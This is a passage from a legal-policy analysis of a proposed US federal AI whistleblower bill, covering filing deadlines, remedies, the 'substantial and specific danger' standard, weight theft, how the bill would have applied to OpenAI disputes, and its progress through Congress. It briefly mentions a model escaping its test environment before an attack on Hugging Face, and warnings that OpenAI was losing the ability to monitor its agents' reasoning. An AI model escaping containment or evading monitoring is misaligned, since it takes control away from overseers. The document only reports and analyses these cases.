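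Workers could miss the first deadline, because they must complain to the department before they can sue and may have only 90 days to do so. The airline rules set that limit, and the bill does not appear to extend it. An engineer who spends four months looking for a new job before she calls a lawyer may already be too late. The six-year period that Legal 500 reports applies to the lawsuit, which the bill also bars more than three years after the worker learned the important facts.

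A worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. The bill does not say whether back pay includes lost shares, which can be worth more than an AI researcher's salary, but the department or the court could order any other appropriate remedy. The bill offers no reward for information, unlike the Senate's bill on export violations.

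Under the bill, employers could not use a contract to take away workers' rights, or require arbitration or mediation before workers seek relief. Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector* quotes Grassley objecting to confidentiality terms that prevent people "that know something's wrong coming to Congress to talk about it". The bill's ban on retaliation also covers the terms of "post-employment", so a company that threatened a former employee's equity over a report to Congress would probably break the law.

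The bill does not ban non-disparagement clauses, and a company could still enforce one against a former employee who criticised it in a newspaper. The bill would probably not have stopped Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams over her memoir.

### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal civil servants. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling the Washington Post that she had too few officers. The court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Harm that depends on speculative or improbable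 conditions does not qualify. In 2010 the same court ruled that Chambers had disclosed a substantial and specific danger.

A judge would not have to follow *Chambers* under a new statute, but courts usually read the same words in the same way. Some AI warnings would meet the *Chambers* factors much more easily than others. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model could escape its test environment, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. If the employee could identify the environment and the weakness, the harm would be concrete and near-term. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade describes about the worst harm possible, but a court might well call it speculative because it does not identify a system or an event.

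Tomek Korbak warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. His warnings fall somewhere between these examples, because they concern particular models but experts disagree about how likely the loss of monitoring is to hurt anyone. The Act would at least not require him to predict harm on the scale that SB 53 does.

As drafted, the bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, but not reports of the danger itself. An engineer who finds a serious fault and immediately tells her manager might not be protected, because the company has not yet failed to respond. I think most judges would try to avoid this result, since it would be perverse to protect her second warning but not her first. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of dangers themselves.

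### Stolen weights and foreign spies

The bill clearly covers a report that a foreign government could steal a leading model's weights. Its definition of a vulnerability includes a lapse that "could potentially allow" a "foreign entity" to acquire the model. The whistleblower would not have to show that anyone had taken the model or that the theft would endanger the public.

The definition applies only to systems about as capable as the best ones at the time. GPT-4 would have met this test in 2023, but an old model might not. A model's weights are only part of a working system, though a court would probably accept that someone who copies the weights has acquired the system.

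The definition is less certain to cover secret methods, like those the hacker may have read about in OpenAI's messages in early 2023. It also may not cover unauthorised use of a model, as with Claude Mythos Preview, if nobody obtains the weights. But an employee could report such use as a probable federal computer crime.

### The bill applied to OpenAI

If the bill had been law since 2023, its effect on the OpenAI disputes would have depended heavily on whom each person told:

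| Disclosure | Recipient | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo | Senior managers and board members | Protection, as a report of a security vulnerability |
| Aschenbrenner's planning document | Three outside researchers | No protection |
| Saunders's testimony on engineers' access to models | A Senate subcommittee | Protection, although he had left OpenAI |
| The 2023 intrusion | The New York Times | No protection |
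| Korbak's warnings about monitoring | People inside OpenAI | Protection if the danger was specific and the recipients could act |
| Korbak's conversations with METR | An outside evaluator | Probably no protection |

The bill would have helped Aschenbrenner most, because it protects reports of weak security even if no law requires better security. OpenAI might argue that sending his memo to outside directors was not protected, since they do not supervise employees or work for the company, but he had also sent it to managers. If he could prove that the memo contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies, the company would have to show that it would have fired him over the planning document alone.

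The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would have a less certain case. Mikita Balesni discussed his proposal on readable reasoning with a board member and a senior executive, who could presumably act on it. But proposing a policy differs from reporting that the company has mishandled a danger, so his case would depend largely on what he said. Even if Jasmine Wang had made a protected report, OpenAI could win by proving that it would have fired her over the executive's inbox anyway.

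The bill's wording might give slightly more protection to employees who talk to METR. California's section 1102.5 refers to another employee who can investigate, whereas the bill refers to another "individual working for the employer". A lawyer could argue that METR's reviewers were working for OpenAI when they examined its records, but evaluators value their independence and would have good reason to deny it. If Congress wants to protect these conversations, adding evaluators to the list of recipients would be better.

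### Trade secrets, overlap and vague terms

Business groups raised most of the likely objections to the federal bill when they opposed SB 53, and the federal bill's vague terms give them more reason to worry. Its definition of AI includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", though it excludes common products such as word processors. The bill also covers any federal offence committed while using AI, so a bank clerk who reported a colleague for committing fraud with an AI tool could arguably qualify as an AI whistleblower.

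Supporters can answer that a narrow definition, like SB 53's definition of a covered employee, also causes uncertainty, and that requiring a reasonable belief would exclude careless accusations. This is a good defence of the "substantial and specific" test, which judges have experience with, but a weaker defence of "appropriately respond", since two competent managers could disagree about the right response to the same test result. Congress could make the section on danger apply only to advanced models without limiting which employees may use it.

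One argument against Grassley's bill is that it overlaps with existing laws, which already protect many whistleblowers. Supporters reply that workers in nuclear power and aviation have protections specific to their industries, while AI workers do not, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. They are right about dangers that break no law. The bill does overlap with existing laws on fraud at listed companies, but this does little harm because a worker could choose the law that fits better.

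Trade secrets are a harder problem for the bill, which has no equivalent of section 1102.5's exception for employers who act against breaches of trade-secret confidentiality. A company might reasonably fear that an employee would give details of an unreleased model to a congressional office that could not keep them safe. In the bill's defence, it protects only "lawful" acts and does not cover disclosures to the press.

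The word "lawful" could also leave some whistleblowers unprotected. Grassley's bill would protect reports of dangers that break no law, but it would not extend the federal immunity from trade-secret claims to those reports. An engineer who used confidential test results to warn a regulator about a lawful project might therefore be sued, and her employer could argue that the bill did not protect her because her disclosure was unlawful. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every confidential report that the bill protects.

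### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, says that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. One was the National Whistleblower Center, whose chairman, Stephen Kohn, had represented the people who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in 2024. He knows these cases well, but the bill would also bring more work to lawyers who represent whistleblowers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

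In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They praised the amendment for covering contractors, but Grassley's original text already covered them. Lau and colleagues discuss chip exports in their account of the later negotiations over the bill, but do not mention the amendment.

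Grassley also tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September, before Congress left for the election campaign. Any one senator can stop this quick procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in its account of another bill. Legal 500 reports the attempt and lists the bill as still pending in November. No public report seems to identify who objected or why.

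Other AI legislation also seems to have had a difficult week. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that a Republican objection blocked a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint safety bill before the election. Neither report shows that the same senator or argument stopped Grassley.

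If the bill lapses, its sponsors could reintroduce it in a friendlier Congress from January 2027. Democrats will have a large House majority and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and two could come from Grassley and Josh Hawley, who sponsor the current bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, included AI whistleblower protections in his plans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

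The bill seems to be one of the AI safety measures more likely to pass, perhaps as part of a larger bill. It has support from both parties, and protecting employees would burden AI companies less than licensing or a pause would. President Trump could still veto it, and his administration has mostly preferred voluntary pledges from AI companies.

### What would happen to state protections

Grassley's bill contains no provision overriding state law, but larger federal bills on AI safety might override (or "pre-empt") it. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. According to Trahan's office, frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11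 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but left in place state rules on how people use AI. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the draft included some whistleblower protections. Neither Saxena nor Crowell & Moring mentions any in the act itself.

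It is unclear whether "federalized" would include SB 53's employee protections. California could argue that they belong to its Labor Code and regulate how companies treat staff, not how they build models. A developer could answer that they are part of a frontier safety law and depend on its definitions. Section 1102.5 and the general whistleblower laws that employees in New York and Illinois rely on would be much less likely to be preempted, because they apply to every industry.

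Trahan has been reworking the act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal rules, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Under her version, California's employee protections should survive unless Congress gives workers protections at least as strong.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, covered in October by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, is clearer about employees. The draft would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which does not say whether employees could sue or would have to rely on a company policy. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft would let states keep addressing whistleblower laws, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not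 Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

But the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Wiblin says this would undo most of the frontier laws in the three states. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language to make clearer that states keep an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators.

Losing those rules could hurt whistleblowers even if every employee protection survived. If Congress replaced SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework with a weaker duty, staff in California would have fewer violations to report under section 1102.5. An equally strong federal duty would avoid this problem, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. It would also make Grassley's bill more useful, because a breach of the safety framework would then count as an AI violation without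 proof of a danger.
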